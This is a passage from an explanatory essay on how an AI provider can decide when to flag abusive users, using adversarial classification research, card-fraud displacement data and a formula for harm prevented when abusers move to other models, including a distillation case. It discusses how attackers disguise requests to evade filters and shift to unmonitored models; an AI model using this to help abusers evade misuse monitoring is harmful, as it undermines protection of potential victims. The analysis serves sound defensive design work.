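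If a false flag costs $20, acting at odds of 0.009 is worthwhile when a miss costs more than about $2,200. The provider should therefore act if the first row is correct, but not if either of the other two is. Ten years without a disaster would make the first row somewhat less likely, but would not rule it out. A single disaster would also be a poor basis for estimating how often disasters happen.

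The provider has to base its estimate on other sources, such as tests of how much a model helps a novice, or the judgement of people who study weapons. Those estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Most missed sessions could never cause a disaster, whatever the user intended, so it helps to estimate the loss separately for each kind of abuse. A single average would make the provider too strict with people who ask about advertising emails and too lenient with people who ask about viruses. Most spam and scams are common and cause limited losses, so a provider could learn a usable average for them if victims' reports reached it. For biology and the most serious cyberattacks, rare extreme cases account for nearly all of the expected loss.

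### Putting probabilities on the attacker's aims

The attacker's gains are uncertain too. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knew the other's values. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues drop that assumption in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*. Adversarial risk analysis is a method for advising one side of a conflict by assigning probabilities to what the other side wants and believes.

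The operator starts with a range of plausible values for the attacker's gain, the cost of a disguise, the attacker's appetite for risk, and the attacker's own estimate of the chance of a flag. A computer draws one value from each range, works out the best disguise for an attacker with those values, and repeats this many times. If $K$ is the number of simulated attackers, the estimated probability that a harmful case $x$ turns into $x'$ is

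$$\hat{P}(x \to x') = \frac{\text{number who turn } x \text{ into } x'}{K}.$$

In the example from the first view, the corrected filter was based on the assumption that the attacker would disguise all 20 harmful emails that looked like $x$ to look like $x'$. One harmful email already looked like $x'$, so 21 would look like $x'$ and none like $x$. If only 60% of simulated attackers choose that disguise and the rest change nothing, the operator should expect 13 that look like $x'$ and eight that still look like $x$. The filter then no longer automatically lets through a careless spammer who sends $x$ undisguised.

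Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, with a simulated spammer who could add one word to each message. The method classified more than 90% of the emails correctly, and did better on the altered mail than an ordinary filter did on the original mail. When they changed the spammer's beliefs about the chance of being flagged, so that the operator's guess about those beliefs was wrong, accuracy stayed above 87%. A filter built on one exact value for those beliefs did about as well when that value was nearly right, but worse when it was far off. Allowing for too much uncertainty also hurt performance, because the operator then prepared for attackers who were unlikely to exist.

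This is encouraging for AI services, where nobody knows the attacker's exact beliefs. But the test varied those beliefs around the operator's guess and did not include an attacker with a completely different aim. The operator still needs a list of possible disguises, training data from before attackers began using them, and a sensible range for each of the attacker's values. The reasoning about beliefs can also go on forever, since the attacker's estimate depends on what the attacker thinks the operator expects. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping when there is no more information to use.

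More importantly, the method does not change the operator's own four values. It can help a provider predict how a weapons developer would word a request, but the provider still has to decide how bad it would be to answer.

### Several kinds of attacker at once

An AI provider faces scammers, competitors and spies at the same time, and often can't tell which one sent a request. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, give the defender a list of attacker types and a probability for each. An attacker of type $i$ who sends case $v$ gains $w_i(v)$ if the case passes and loses $\ell_i(v)$ if the defender detects it. With a detection probability of $\pi(v)$, the attacker expects

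$$w_i(v) - \pi(v)\,\big[w_i(v) + \ell_i(v)\big].$$

The defender picks a limit $G_i$ on what each type can expect to gain. To enforce all the limits with as few false flags as possible, it should detect $v$ with probability

$$\pi(v) = \max\left\{0,\; \max_i \frac{w_i(v) - G_i}{w_i(v) + \ell_i(v)}\right\}.$$

Suppose a scammer gains 10 from an answer and a weapons developer gains 1,000, and each loses 10 instead if caught. To limit the scammer's expected gain to 5, the provider has to catch them 25% of the time. To limit the weapons developer's to 100, it has to catch them 89% of the time. If both might send the same request, the provider has to flag it 89% of the time, including when an innocent user sends it. If the request is useful only to scammers, 25% is enough. The flag rate for a request therefore depends on the attacker who could gain the most from it, whoever actually sends it.

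This solution resembles the random thresholds of Dritsoula and colleagues, except that a detected attacker no longer keeps the whole reward. The solution also requires only one number per attacker type, however many features a case has, so a defender can compute it for large problems.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated the method with 284,807 card payments made by Europeans in September 2013, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. They replaced the real frauds with a simulated thief who gains the amount $A$ if a payment passes and nothing if the bank detects it. For this thief the formula becomes

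$$\pi(A) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{G}{A}\right).$$

If the limit $G$ is €70, the bank flags no payments below €70, half of €140 payments and 90% of €700 payments. A thief who tries to take more than €70 is caught more often, so the expected gain stays at €70. The best limit depended on the harm from blocking a genuine payment. The bank flagged about 90% of €700 payments when that harm was 0.6% of the payment, but only about 10% when it was 7.4%.

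No bank could flag nine out of ten genuine €700 payments. The figure is so high because the detector used only one of the data's features, the amount. Roussillon and Loiseau present the test as a simple illustration, and it included only one type of thief, so it did not examine the method's main advantage on card data.

The method can use labelled cases to estimate the share of attacks, the mix of attacker types and the behaviour of innocent users. The defender still has to supply the gains and losses for every attacker type and the loss from each false flag. The model also assumes that the defender loses what the attacker gains, or at least a fixed fraction of it. That is reasonable for a stolen payment but much less so for a weapon, whose victims may lose far more than its maker gains.

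Learning the mix of attackers from past cases is especially risky when the worst type is rare. If no weapons developer appears in the labelled data, the calculation gives that type a weight of zero and takes no account of what such a person can gain. A version that learns from live traffic has a related problem, because it assumes that the defender finds out after each decision whether the user was an attacker and of which type. An AI provider seldom learns this about abuse it missed. The provider would have to set the weight of the most dangerous type by judgement, and the quality of the result would depend on that judgement.

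### Fraud that moves

Flagging an abuser also prevents less harm if the abuser does the same thing somewhere else. This shift is well documented in payment statistics. Cards with a microchip are much harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe, and when other developed countries adopted them, fraud moved from shops to online and telephone payments. Cordray (2016), in *Why US Card Fraud Is Now Present and Accounted For*, expected the same to happen in the United States as banks and shops there adopted chip cards.

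The Federal Reserve's figures fit this prediction. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports that the share of in-person card spending that used a chip rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016.

| Card fraud in the United States | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |
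| Fraud per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 |

Remote fraud rose by more than in-person fraud fell. Some of the rise would have happened without the chips, because people were also spending more online, so it doesn't show that the chips achieved nothing. But growth in spending can't explain the whole rise, because fraud also rose as a share of remote spending. Total fraud hardly changed relative to spending, which suggests that many thieves adapted within the year.

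The longer British record is more encouraging. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Losses from remote purchases fell slightly, from £432 million to £424 million, and card fraud as a whole fell by about a third relative to spending. British cards had chips long before 2016, so these figures mainly reflect the spread of chips abroad and new checks on online payments. Criminals still found ways around the checks, often by persuading customers to reveal the passcodes their banks sent them, but they made less from each card.

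Some fraud also moved to places without the new protection. Criminals typically use counterfeit British cards in countries that have not yet switched to chips. For cards issued in the European Economic Area, the fraud rate on payments to recipients outside the area, where the rules on strong authentication do not apply, is about 17 times the rate on domestic payments. A bank's or country's protection is therefore worth more once others adopt it.

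### When moving an abuser reduces the harm

For an AI provider, let $m$ be the share of flagged abusers who move to another model, and $h$ the harm they do there relative to the harm they would have done if they had stayed. The share of the harm that the flag prevents is

$$1 - mh.$$

| Share who move | Relative harm after moving | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% | 28% |
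| 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 120% | −8% |

The outcome in the last row is possible if the first provider would probably have caught the abuser later, and the new model runs on the abuser's own computer, where nobody monitors it. The first provider also loses the chance to warn victims or help the police.

This changes the flagging rule. When a miss cost 1,000, the odds of abuse had to exceed 0.011. If the flag prevents only 28% of that harm, 720 of the 1,000 remains after a correct flag, and the threshold becomes

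$$\frac{1 + 10}{(1 - 720) + 1{,}000} \approx 0.039.$$

The provider should then be more than three times as sure before it acts against a user.

For ordinary scams, $h$ is probably close to 1, because many models can write a convincing message. Driving a scammer to another provider hardly protects victims unless the move wastes the scammer's time or the next provider also catches them. For the most dangerous biology and cyberattacks, $h$ may be low, because only a few leading models can give attackers the help they need. It will rise as other models improve, unless their developers add comparable safeguards. A flag that prevents a great deal of harm this year may therefore prevent little in two years, even if the monitor is just as accurate.

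In distillation, the provider's interest differs from everyone else's. When Zhipu gave up on Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, it stopped getting Fable's answers. Anthropic still lost answers from the older model, and the competitor bore part of the loss. This was a success if the aim is to protect one company's best model, but if the aim is to stop Zhipu from learning from American models, much depends on how much worse the substitutes were for distillation.

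A provider that looks only at its own service will count every abuser who leaves as a full success, so it will overestimate what its flags achieve and flag too much. But it may also ignore harm to outsiders, because that harm doesn't fall on the provider, and so flag too little. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Card issuers have less of this problem when they must refund their customers, because when fraud moves from shops to the internet, the same bank often has to refund that fraud too.
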